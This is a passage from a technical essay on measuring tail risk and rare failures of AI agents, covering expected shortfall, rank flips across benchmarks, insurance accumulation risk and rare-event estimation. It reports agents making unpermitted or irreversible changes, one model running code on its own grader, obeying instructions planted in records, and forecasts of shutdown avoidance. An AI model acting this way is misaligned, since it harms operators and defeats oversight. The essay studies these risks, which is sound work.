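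Nitsure and colleagues had earlier found a larger change in rank. They compared 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics, including the similarity between a model's answer and the expected one. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often one model beats the others, but close to last by their dominance tests, because its worst answers were very poor.

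This flip is closer to the one between error rate and ES than to the one between expected loss and ES, because a win rate ignores severity and counts a narrow defeat the same as a disastrous one. An average score would have included at least some of the damage from Flan-T5's worst answers. The same study also compared five models on toxic language. On the combined set of prompts, quantiles and tail averages ranked the models in the same order, with MosaicML's MPT model first and the largest Llama 2 model last.

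Both studies use judges or automatic metrics to score written answers and do not measure the costs of actions. An answer with a risk score of 8 does not necessarily cost twice as much as one with a score of 4. In *SHARP*, models can also lower their risk scores by refusing to answer, and two of the three judges are among the 11 models tested. The results show how rankings can change in practice, but not how often an operator would choose a different agent if it measured losses in dollars.

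### Flips in what agents do

Tests of agents more often record both whether an agent completed the task and whether it caused a particular kind of harm. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in running business software, such as a chat service whose messages had become slow. Hidden checks in the 20 tasks tested whether the service recovered under continuing traffic and whether the repair survived a restart. A run failed if it missed either requirement or if the agent made a change that the task did not permit. Ten models made 3,000 runs in total.

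Fu and colleagues report each model's pass rate and the share of its failures that they put down to unpermitted changes. Multiplying that share by the number of failures gives an approximate rate per run. These are the rates for the six models with the highest pass rates:

| Model | Runs that pass | Runs with an unpermitted change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 11% |
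| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 21% |

GPT-6 Astra comes first on both measures. Claude Opus 5.5 passes far more often than GPT-6 Sol but makes unpermitted changes almost twice as often, so an operator's choice between them depends on what such a change costs. If a failed repair costs $100, the two models have equal expected losses when an unpermitted change adds a further $290 or so. Opus 5.5 is the better choice below that amount and GPT-6 Sol above it.

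The rates are uncertain. Fu and colleagues assign each failure to one class, and they put runs in which the agent never declared itself finished in a separate class, even if the agent also made an unpermitted change. GPT-6 Sol had about 46 such runs and Opus 5.5 about 21. The order of the two models would reverse only if more than about 60% of these runs also contained an unpermitted change. The failure counts by model also add up to 1,948, but 1,139 passes in 3,000 runs leave only 1,861 failures. Using the pass rates instead gives 9% for Opus 5.5 and 6% for GPT-6 Sol, so the order stays the same. With only 20 tasks, the intervals around the pass rates are wide, from 39% to 69% for Opus 5.5 and from 26% to 53% for GPT-6 Sol.

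A rate of unpermitted changes is still an error rate, though for a more worrying kind of error. Of the 439 unpermitted changes with a detailed record, 57 moved the correct setting too far and 51 altered protected settings of the database server. Each counts once, though the harm they cause could differ enormously. The rates exclude the most alarming action, which happened during an earlier version of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the part of the system that graded its work, because a fault in the test environment allowed it to. A single event like this is not enough to estimate a probability reliably, but it could account for most of an agent's expected loss.

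Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and similar purposes. Each task has a clean version and versions with up to four hazards. The hazards are a request from an acquaintance of the user for a change that only the user should authorise, an unrelated instruction embedded in a record, a request that needs an app outside the task, and a failed action with an error message that leaves it unclear whether the action took effect. The average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present.

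The researchers also recorded collateral, which means irreversible effects outside the scope of the task. The table shows seven of the 16 models:

| Model | Pass rate, clean | Pass rate, all hazards | Collateral, all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 29.5% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 45.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% | 33.2% |
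| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.6% | 38.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 33.1% | 14.2% | 7.0% |

GPT-6 Astra moves from fifth place on clean tasks to first on tasks with hazards, and Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from joint third to eighth. The measure is the same in both columns, so these changes come from the test environment. Agents can also change places when a tester repeats each task many more times or adds up losses over a year of runs. Results can depend on who does the testing as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive or unauthorised actions, but *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, describes independent evaluations that cast doubt on this.

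Two agents can also change places when the same runs are ranked by a different measure. With all hazards present, Claude Fable 5.1 passes more often than GPT-5.6 Luna but causes collateral more than three times as often. The request to use another app reached Fable in 94% of runs and Luna in 88%, so the difference in exposure does not explain the gap in collateral. When the request reached them, Fable tried to write to the forbidden app 35% of the time and Luna 11%. A weak agent, however, can have little collateral merely because it never reaches the message that would mislead it. The same request reached Qwen3.5 122B in only 35% of runs.

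The loss from this behaviour could vary widely. The planted messages include a request to email a receipt for a refund and a request for the user's new payment password by text. Lia and Dipta do not assign values to these losses, so their results cannot show which model has the higher expected loss or ES.

The choice between Fable and Luna depends on how much collateral damage costs and how often hazards occur. Suppose a failed task costs $100. If every run contains all four hazards, the two agents have equal expected losses when collateral damage costs an additional $76 or so. If only one run in 100 contains the hazards, and collateral damage in clean runs is negligible, that figure rises to about $7,200, because Fable's much higher pass rate on clean tasks counts for more. To choose between them, an operator would therefore need to know how often such hazards occur in its own work, which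 a benchmark that plants them deliberately cannot measure.

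## Losses over many runs and many agents

A retailer that budgets by the year needs to know its total loss over all runs, and agents can rank differently by this total than by the loss in a single run. Suppose each agent completes 10,000 independent runs a year, and the retailer rebuilds its database for $1,000,000 every time Agent C destroys it. The yearly figures are rounded.

| Agent | 99% VaR, one run | 99% ES, one run | Expected loss, year | 99% VaR, year | 99% ES, year |
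|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $100 | $100,000 | $107,000 | $108,000 |
| B | $100 | $590 | $69,000 | $109,000 | $116,000 |
| C | $0 | $10,099 | $1.01 million | $4.01 million | $4.4 million |
| D | $0 | $50 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $74,000 |

By VaR, C ties with D as the best agent for a single run but is by far the worst over a year. B's ES is almost six times A's for a single run but only about 7% higher over a year.

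### Why some tails average out

Agent C destroys the database in one run out of 10,000, which is too rare to affect the 99% VaR of a single run. Over a year of 10,000 runs, however, it does so once on average. The database is never destroyed in about 37% of years, and is destroyed once in 37%, twice in 18%, three times in 6% and at least four times in 1.9%. Only 98.1% of years have three or fewer of these losses, so the 99% VaR for a year is the cost of four, $4 million, plus about $10,000 in wrong refunds.

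Agent B makes ten double payments in an average year and more than 18 in fewer than 1% of years. Eighteen double payments cost $90,000, and wrong refunds add about $19,000.

The relative spread of the yearly total depends mainly on the expected number of large losses. If that number is λ, the actual number typically differs from it by about √λ. The retailer should expect 10 ± 3 large losses a year from B and 1 ± 1 from C. B's ES is 86 times its expected loss for a single run, but large losses are frequent enough over a year that the ratio falls to 1.7. The yearly ratio is still 4.4 for C, and it is 15 for D, which has only 0.1 expected large losses a year.

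The ranking of A and B also depends on how many runs the retailer does each year. If it doubles its volume to 20,000 runs, the yearly ES is about $211,000 for A and $203,000 for B, so B moves ahead.

### One large loss or many ordinary ones

A bad year for Agent B contains more double payments than usual, each of ordinary size. If losses have a heavy tail, a very bad year usually contains one enormous loss instead. When such losses are independent, the probability of a large total is of the same order as the probability of a single loss that large. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) calls this the principle of one large jump; it is also called the single-big-jump principle.

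The probability for the largest loss is easy to calculate. As *Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion* (2024) sets out, the largest of n losses stays at or below x only if every one of them does. For large x, this gives

P(total > x) ≈ 1 − (1 − P(L > x))^n ≈ n · P(L > x).

The last step works because two runs rarely exceed x in the same year. For Agent D and a threshold of $40,000, n · P(L > x) is 10,000 × 0.001% = 0.1, while the exact probability is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.095. The approximation is slightly too high because it counts a year with two wrong payments twice.

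D shows how the counting works but does not have a heavy tail. Its maximum single loss is $50,000, so the formula gives a probability of zero for any yearly loss above that. But D makes at least two wrong payments, losing at least $100,000, in about 0.5% of years.

A power law illustrates this better. Suppose one run in 1,000 loses more than $1,000 and the tail index is 1. One run in a million then loses more than $1 million, so a year of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million in total. The yearly 99% VaR is therefore roughly $1 million, and when a year's losses exceed it, a single run has usually caused most of them. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) tests the principle numerically by comparing sums with their largest terms, and notes that it also holds for some distributions with lighter tails than a power law.

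If P(L > x) is proportional to x^(−a), the formula also shows that spreading risk over more runs helps only when the index a is above 1. Far enough into the tail, the loss that the total over n runs exceeds with a fixed small probability is proportional to n^(1/a), so doubling the number of runs multiplies this loss by about 1.4 if a is 2, by 2 if a is 1, and by 4 if a is 0.5.

An insurer with an index of 0.5 that doubles its number of policies would thus double its premium income but quadruple the loss it must be able to survive. Trout and colleagues likewise warn that with sufficiently heavy tails, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. This argument holds only if losses have no cap, or one so high that they hardly ever reach it. A payout limit on every policy makes diversification work again once the insurer has enough independent policies.

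### Runs that fail together

All the yearly totals so far are calculated as if runs fail independently. Suppose a faulty update has a 2% chance each year of making every run of Agent A fail that year. In such a year, A loses $100 in each of 10,000 runs, for a total of $1 million. Its yearly 99% VaR rises from about $107,000 to $1 million, while its expected yearly loss rises only from $100,000 to $118,000.

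This fault barely changes the measures for a single run. A's expected loss rises from $10 to $11.80, and its 99% VaR and ES both stay at $100 because no run can lose more than that. A test of 1,000 runs before the update would not reveal the fault either. To include such a fault in the yearly total, the retailer has to estimate how likely the runs are to fail together.

If the yearly chance of the fault were 0.5% instead of 2%, VaR would be about $108,000, almost the same as without the fault. ES would be about $554,000, because half of the worst 1% of years would cost $1 million each. Because ES is subadditive, its value for 10,000 runs can't exceed 10,000 times its value for one run. For A, that limit is $1 million, and ES reaches it when the probability that all the runs fail together is at least 1%.

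These figures apply only if nobody notices the fault for a year. If the retailer notices within a day, about 27 runs will have failed, at a cost of $2,700. But Trout and colleagues caution that agents often fail silently, producing output that looks plausible but is wrong. The time taken to detect a shared fault can therefore matter more than the cost of each error.

Dependence also changes the single-big-jump formula. If all n runs had the same loss, the total would exceed x whenever that loss exceeded x/n. Under a power law with index a, the probability that the total exceeds x is then n^a · P(L > x) instead of n · P(L > x). With an index of 2 and 10,000 runs, the probability is 10,000 times as high as the original formula gives. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies the cases in between, where losses are independent once a shared factor is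 known, and examines how strong the dependence can be before the single-big-jump principle fails.

### Three model providers

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each of which uses Agent A for 10,000 runs a year with a 2% chance of the year-long fault. The expected total is $118 million a year however the faults are connected, but the 99% VaR differs widely:

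| How the faults are connected | 99% VaR of the insurer's yearly total |
|---|---|
| Each retailer has its own fault | $128 million |
| Three providers with separate faults serve a third of the retailers each | $400 million |
| One provider serves every retailer | $1 billion |

To cover 99% of years, the insurer needs about $10 million above the expected loss with separate faults, but $882 million with a single provider. This illustrates Trout and colleagues' point that insurers need much more capital for the same expected loss if the losses vary more.

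The case with three providers is close to the market that Trout and colleagues describe, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing and storage that agents run on. A fault at one provider could reach every product built on its model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic.

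The report by Trout and colleagues sorts accumulation risks into three kinds:

- single points of failure, such as a model provider, a cloud company or a widely used application;
- correlations, where many separate deployments suffer from the same outside event, such as a court ruling that extends liability or an attack that works on nearly all models;
- systemic risks, which arise when agents influence one another.

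Agents can influence one another's judgment. In one study, two agents faced the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw. Multiplying a single agent's error rate by the number of agents would miss this kind of failure, because the failure depends on what the agents tell each other.

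Trout and colleagues also give reasons why the danger may be smaller than the market shares suggest. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also fix flaws quickly. A backup helps most when a provider's service stops working. It helps less when the main model keeps running but makes plausible mistakes, because nothing prompts the developer to switch.

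They judge accumulation risk to be "currently low or manageable", though they expect this to change quickly. No multi-agent failure has yet caused a catastrophic loss. Insurers limit their exposure by excluding failures of model providers and capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. Businesses that use the agents bear the excluded losses.

These judgements do not come from a measured distribution of yearly losses. The lead author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if businesses want insurance for AI. To improve the evidence, Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to estimate 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses for specific scenarios (yearly VaR at 99% and 99.6%). They also want insurers to record how many agents depend on the same models, cloud services and data sources, which they say nobody does systematically.

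### A shared budget within one run

Losses also add up within a run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* describes a method, TAS, that gives each run a budget for safety costs. Every step uses some of it, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones.

A set of rules first gives each step a risk score. The base score is 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on the risk level, and factors raise or lower it according to what the step does. Writing data multiplies it by 1.3, for example, and an irreversible action by 2.2. A language model then scores the step too, and TAS combines the two scores. On the rules alone, writing data at the second-highest risk level scores 6 × 1.3 = 7.8. Three such steps would each stay under a per-step limit of 20, but they add up to 23.4, so the third would exceed the paper's cumulative budget of 20.

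TAS limits the tail of the total cost of a run, C, instead of its average:

∫ σ(u) · q(u) du ≤ 20, with u running from 0.95 to 1.

Here q(u) is the u-quantile of C, and σ(u) is a weight that increases with u. This is a spectral measure of the kind Acerbi defined. The experiments use weights proportional to e^u, which rise by only about 5% between u = 0.95 and u = 1, so the measure is almost the same as 95% ES.

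In practice, TAS calculates the tail for each step rather than for the whole run. Before acting, it generates 200 possible outputs for the planned action, scores them, and takes the weighted average of the worst scores. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the action and tries another. After a few failed attempts, it ends the run with a safe reply.

Checking one step at a time does not guarantee that the whole run stays within the limit. Suppose the budget is 20, and each step has a 0.9% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss. The 95% ES of one step is 0.9% × 100 / 5% = 18, which is within the budget. Until a loss occurs, the remaining budget stays at 20, so TAS allows each next step too. Over 50 such steps, the chance of at least one loss is about 36%. The worst 5% of runs therefore all lose 100, and the 95% ES of the run is 100, five times the budget.

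The experiments mainly measured how often attacks succeeded. On one benchmark, TAS reduced the average success rate across four language models from 76.9% to 45.2% for direct attacks, in which the malicious instruction is in the request itself. For indirect attacks, in which the agent finds the instruction in material it reads, the average fell from 48.6% to 29.7%. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS reduced the success rate from 47.5% to 3.9% for GPT-4o, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than without the defence. But TAS flagged 36.7% of harmless cases in that test as risky.

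The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. For GPT-5.2, replacing the tail measure with an average raised the success rate of direct attacks from 48% to 78%, and removing the shared budget raised it to 81%. This supports both components, but both rates are higher than the 70% measured with no defence, so the missing parts alone probably do not explain the increases. Removing the weights raised the rate for GPT-4o from 40% to 67.5%, which is surprising because the weights are almost equal.

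These results do not establish that TAS reduces tail losses. An attack success rate is a kind of error rate, so it does not measure severity. The paper also plots the distribution of step costs, in which TAS has the smallest tail, but these are risk scores for single steps, not measured losses for whole runs. TAS rejects steps with high scores, so it should do well on this measure even if the scores predict actual harm poorly. The scoring rules do not use the amount of a payment, although the language model's input may include it. A convincing test would assign dollar losses to complete runs and compare the worst few per cent with and without TAS.

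### When a limit conflicts with itself

A run can also meet a tail limit at the start and exceed it partway through. Suppose the retailer allows a run only if its 99% ES is at most $1,200. One invoice in ten has an unfamiliar layout, on which the agent has a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Before the run, the chance of this loss is 0.1%, so ES is $1,000 and the run can start. If the agent then opens an unfamiliar invoice, ES rises to $10,000 and the run must stop under the same limit. By then the agent may have cancelled an old order without placing the new one.

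A change of this kind can be reasonable, because the agent has received bad news. The expected loss also rises, from $10 to $100. A change that occurs regardless of the news is harder to justify. Suppose instead that 0.5% of invoices are in a foreign currency, and the agent always loses $1,000 on them. On all other invoices it has a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000. Before the run, the worst 1% of cases include both kinds of loss, and ES is $500 + $995 = $1,495, which is over the limit. Once the agent has opened the invoice, ES is $1,000 for either kind of invoice, which is within the limit. The retailer would therefore refuse to start a run that it would be willing to continue whichever kind of invoice the agent found.

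Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, call such behaviour time-inconsistent. Under a time-consistent measure, if one loss is at least as risky as another in every situation that could arise at the next step, it is also at least as risky now. The expected loss meets this condition because its value at the start is the average of its possible later values. The maximum loss also meets it because its value at the start is the largest of its possible later values. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) concludes that optimisation problems with most coherent risk measures are not time-consistent.

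One remedy is to calculate the risk backwards from the end of the run, one step at a time. For the invoices, the retailer first finds the ES after the agent has opened each kind, and then takes the ES of those results. This is consistent, but it can differ greatly from the ES of the whole run:

| Case | ES of the whole run | ES calculated step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layouts | $1,000 | $10,000 |
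| Foreign currency | $1,495 | $1,000 |

Managers told Iancu and colleagues that they expected the stepwise method to be too cautious, since it takes the tail of a tail. The researchers show that it can be either too cautious or not cautious enough. They add that the result is hard to interpret because it is no longer the average of the worst 1% of runs.

Another remedy keeps the ES of the whole run but changes the level as the run proceeds. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes earlier work that splits CVaR over time this way. The worst 1% of all runs are the worst 10% of runs that include an invoice with an unfamiliar layout. After opening such an invoice, the retailer should therefore use 90% ES, which is $1,000, the same as the 99% ES at the start. The run can then continue under the original limit, but the retailer has to accept a risk partway through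 that it would reject if it considered only the rest of the run.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, builds time consistency into a control for agents. Before an agent changes a database or makes a payment, the control calculates a reserve for that action by comparing it with a safe alternative, such as asking a person. The action goes ahead only if its reserve fits the remaining budget. The method uses entropic risk measures, which have the form

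(1/θ) · log E[exp(θL)],

where a larger θ means more caution. They are time-consistent because the average of exp(θL) at the start equals the average of its later averages. However, they are not coherent, since doubling every loss does not simply double the risk.

In a trial with three language models and a live database, the control prevented all losses when the budget was low. The models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal. Across four test environments, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act varied by a factor of 22. Chen prices single tool calls rather than a year of cover, so these reserves do not show how much an operator would need if one fault affected thousands of runs at once.

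## Estimating the tail from a limited number of test runs

The retailer has so far known every probability exactly. In practice it would have to estimate them from test runs. If it runs each agent 1,000 times, Agent A makes about 100 wrong refunds, which is enough to measure its losses well. The other three often show none of the errors that matter most:

| Agent | Severe error | Chance that 1,000 runs show none | Average loss in such a test | True expected loss |
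|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | double payment | 37% | about $1.90 | $6.90 |
| C | destroyed database | 90% | about $1 | $100.99 |
| D | wrong payment | 99% | $0 | $0.50 |

C therefore usually appears to lose $1 per run and ranks well ahead of A. The usual 95% interval around C's average, calculated from the test losses, runs from about $0.40 to $1.60, so it doesn't reflect the risk of a destroyed database. A bootstrap, the method behind SHARP's overlapping intervals, gives much the same interval because it only resamples the test runs, none of which destroyed the database.

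### How many clean runs rule out a disaster

If an agent causes a disaster with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean test would be. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

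p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the retailer can exclude disaster rates above about 3 in 1,000, but that limit is 30 times C's actual rate. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and excluding D's rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the test includes one disaster, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

The bound means that if the failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 tests of n runs would show no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n.

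The retailer can also express the bound in dollars. If a disaster costs M, the retailer needs 3M/t clean runs to show that the disaster adds no more than t to the expected loss per run. For a database worth $1,000,000 and a limit of $10 per run, the retailer needs 300,000 clean runs. A reliable backup that reduces the cost to $1,000 lowers that number to 300.

Repeating the same tasks does not always improve the estimate. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on each of 26 τ-bench tasks, for a total of 130 runs per agent. If the task determines whether a disaster happens, all five attempts at a task have the same result, and the effective sample size is 26. A test with no disasters would then rule out only disasters that affect more than about 11% of tasks.

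Measuring a disaster rate takes many more runs than ruling it out. If each of n runs has probability p of disaster, the number of disasters averages np and typically varies by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np), and estimating p to within about 10% takes 100/p runs. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, this is 10 million runs. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the same figure and describes such a budget as infeasible for conversations of several turns. For a rate of one in a billion, it is 100 billion runs, a figure also given in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). Agent C would need a million runs, which at $1 each would cost as much as the database.

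### Slow convergence in a heavy tail

With a heavy tail, even the average loss is hard to measure. Suppose losses follow a power law with a tail index a between 1 and 2, so that the average is finite but the variance is not. The largest of n losses then grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/a), and this one loss can account for much of the error in the total. Dividing by n shows that the typical error of the average shrinks only in proportion to

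n^(1/a − 1).

To halve the error, a tester has to multiply the number of runs by 2^(a/(a − 1)):

| Tail index | Runs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| above 2 | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times as many |

At a tail index of 1.1, cutting the error in the estimated average loss to a tenth would take 100 billion times as many runs. Most tests also underestimate the average because they miss the largest losses. In practice, an agent's losses have a cap, so halving the error eventually takes only four times as many runs, but only once the test is large enough to include losses near the cap regularly.

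Estimates of expected shortfall (ES) are usually even noisier. The 99% ES depends on the worst 1% of runs, which is ten runs in a test of 1,000. For Agent B, the estimate is $100 if none of these ten is a double payment, and each double payment adds $490. The estimate is therefore $100 in 37% of tests, which would tie B with Agent A. It is the correct $590 in another 37%, $1,080 in 18% and more than that in 8%.

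When losses follow a power law with an index of 3 over their whole range, a test of 1,000 runs typically measures the average loss to within 2% but the 99% ES only to within about 21%. Measuring ES as accurately as the average would take about 130 times as many runs. For some agents, though, ES is as easy to measure as the average, or easier. Agent A's 99% ES is $100 in practically every test, while its average loss varies by about $1. Agent C's ES and average loss have nearly the same relative error, because both depend almost entirely on how often it destroys the database.

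### Fitting a curve to the tail

Fitting a curve to the largest losses might seem to reduce the number of test runs needed, since the curve extends beyond the data. The standard approach fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is 1/a for a power law with tail exponent a, zero for an exponential tail, and negative if the losses have an upper limit.

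Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated ξ from toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. If the scores were dollar losses, that increase would make ES about 11 times as large for the same VaR. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, yet the fitted curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

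By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes at least 31,400 prompts per model if the tails are close to exponential, and more if they are heavy. A tester would need about 4,400 losses above the threshold from each agent to distinguish a tail index of 1.5 from one of 1.3. If an agent causes a loss in 1% of its runs, the tester would need to run it at least 440,000 times.

Tail estimates can be wrong even with a large sample. With 30,000 prompts, the four models still appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, but the scores could not exceed 1 and the curve fitted poorly for three of the models. When Zhou rescaled the scores to remove this limit, ξ fell to about zero or below. Severity grades for agents also have a fixed maximum, so they could lead to the same mistake.

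### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates probabilities instead of losses. A model that refuses a harmful request when tested once may still comply once in 1,000 attempts. Each query therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if none appears in an ordinary test. The highest of these probabilities is likely to rise as the model receives more queries, and the paper forecasts how quickly.

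The researchers estimate the probability p of failure for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line if the scores have a Gumbel tail, which falls off exponentially. The researchers fit a line to the points and extend it to estimate the scores of queries too rare to appear in the test.

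For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, or 10^(−3), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%, or 10^(−2). On a straight line, the exponent is multiplied by the same factor, here two-thirds, each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is 10^(−1.33), or 4.6%, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^(−0.89), or 13%, for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The paper's higher figure of 86% covers only forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low in 34% of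 cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries.

The researchers also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst probability were off by an average of only 5 percentage points, but the actions were answers to multiple-choice questions. A model that chooses the safe answer to such a question may act differently when it has real tools.

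The method would need a probability of disaster for each task given to an agent. Estimating these probabilities by repetition takes many runs, since 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks add up to a million. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the model's probability of giving one particular answer. That works for a fixed sentence, but not for the many different ways an agent could delete a database.

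The forecast also relies on the tail continuing smoothly beyond the test. If Agent C destroys the database only when it meets one unusual invoice format, every task in a test without that format has a zero probability of disaster, so there is no line to extend. The method works better for an agent that has a small chance of disaster on many tasks, some riskier than others.

### Making failures more common

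Importance sampling deliberately makes a rare failure more common and then corrects for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a proposal model, a version of the original model that produces harmful answers more often. They sample k answers from it and calculate

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if a judge considers the answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that answer under the original model, and q is its probability under the proposal model. The ratio p/q gives less weight to answers that the proposal model produces more often than the original. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal model can produce every answer the original can.

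Suppose a modified version of Agent C destroys the database in 10% of its runs, and each of those runs is 1,000 times less likely under the original. In a test of 1,000 runs, the modified version destroys the database about 100 times, so each of those failures gets a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate for the original is 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a typical error of just under 10% of that figure. Testing the original directly would take over a million runs to reach the same accuracy.

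This is an ideal case, because real weights vary from run to run. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average, and the comparison excluded queries whose plain samples contained none. The estimates are therefore less certain to be accurate for rarer failures.

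The study also found that repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. When the researchers took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. The study reports that with more samples, Llama at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. Its passage on this reversal calls the model "Llama-3.2-8B", apparently by mistake. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. This measure counts a request that produces harm once in 10,000 attempts the same as one that does so half the time, so it does not show which model would cause more harm in use.

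A retailer could use importance sampling only if it had access to the model's weights, which providers of commercial agents often withhold. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, though they propose an extension to conversations of several turns. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps, so small differences compound over many steps. If each of 50 steps is 1.1 times as likely under the original model as under the proposal model, the run has a weight of 1.1^50, or about 117, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

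Yang and colleagues are motivated by agents that might delete a production database, but they tested their version of importance sampling on simpler events, such as whether a small language model's text contains a particular word. These events are easier to check because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step, so the researchers can add up the chosen word's probabilities without waiting for it to appear. For words with a probability below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, the 95th-percentile error still averaged a factor of about 16.

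They warn that an estimate can look reliable even if the proposal model has missed some of the ways a failure can happen. Suppose half of Agent C's disasters come from misleading text in invoices and half from a faulty clean-up script, but the modified agent makes only the first kind more common. Most tests would then give closely matching estimates of the rate, near 1 in 20,000.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

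The probability of a disaster that requires several steps may be easier to estimate one step at a time. Suppose Agent C opens the database's administration tool in 5% of runs, requests a deletion in 2% of those, and confirms it in 10% of those. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a confirmed deletion per run. The tester can save the state of the test system whenever the agent reaches a new stage and start further runs from there. With 1,000 runs for each stage, the estimate's typical error is about 28% of the true value, if the saved states are varied enough. Plain testing would need about 130,000 complete runs to be as precise.

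This approach requires only a test system that can return to a saved state, not the model's weights. But the tester has to know the stages in advance. If the agent can also destroy the database through a script that never opens the administration tool, the product leaves out those disasters.

*SCARCE* applies a method of this kind, subset simulation, to attacks on language models. No obvious scale measures how close a conversation is to a safety failure, so the method learns one from the model's internal representations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that samples from the original model but concentrates on partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. The paper estimates that plain sampling would need about a million samples for a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the figure in *SCARCE*. A million samples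 would contain about ten events, enough for an estimate with an error of about 32%.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics that steer sampling towards rare outputs. Yang and colleagues report that this approach found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, but they developed a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies another staged method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to a model's internal activations.

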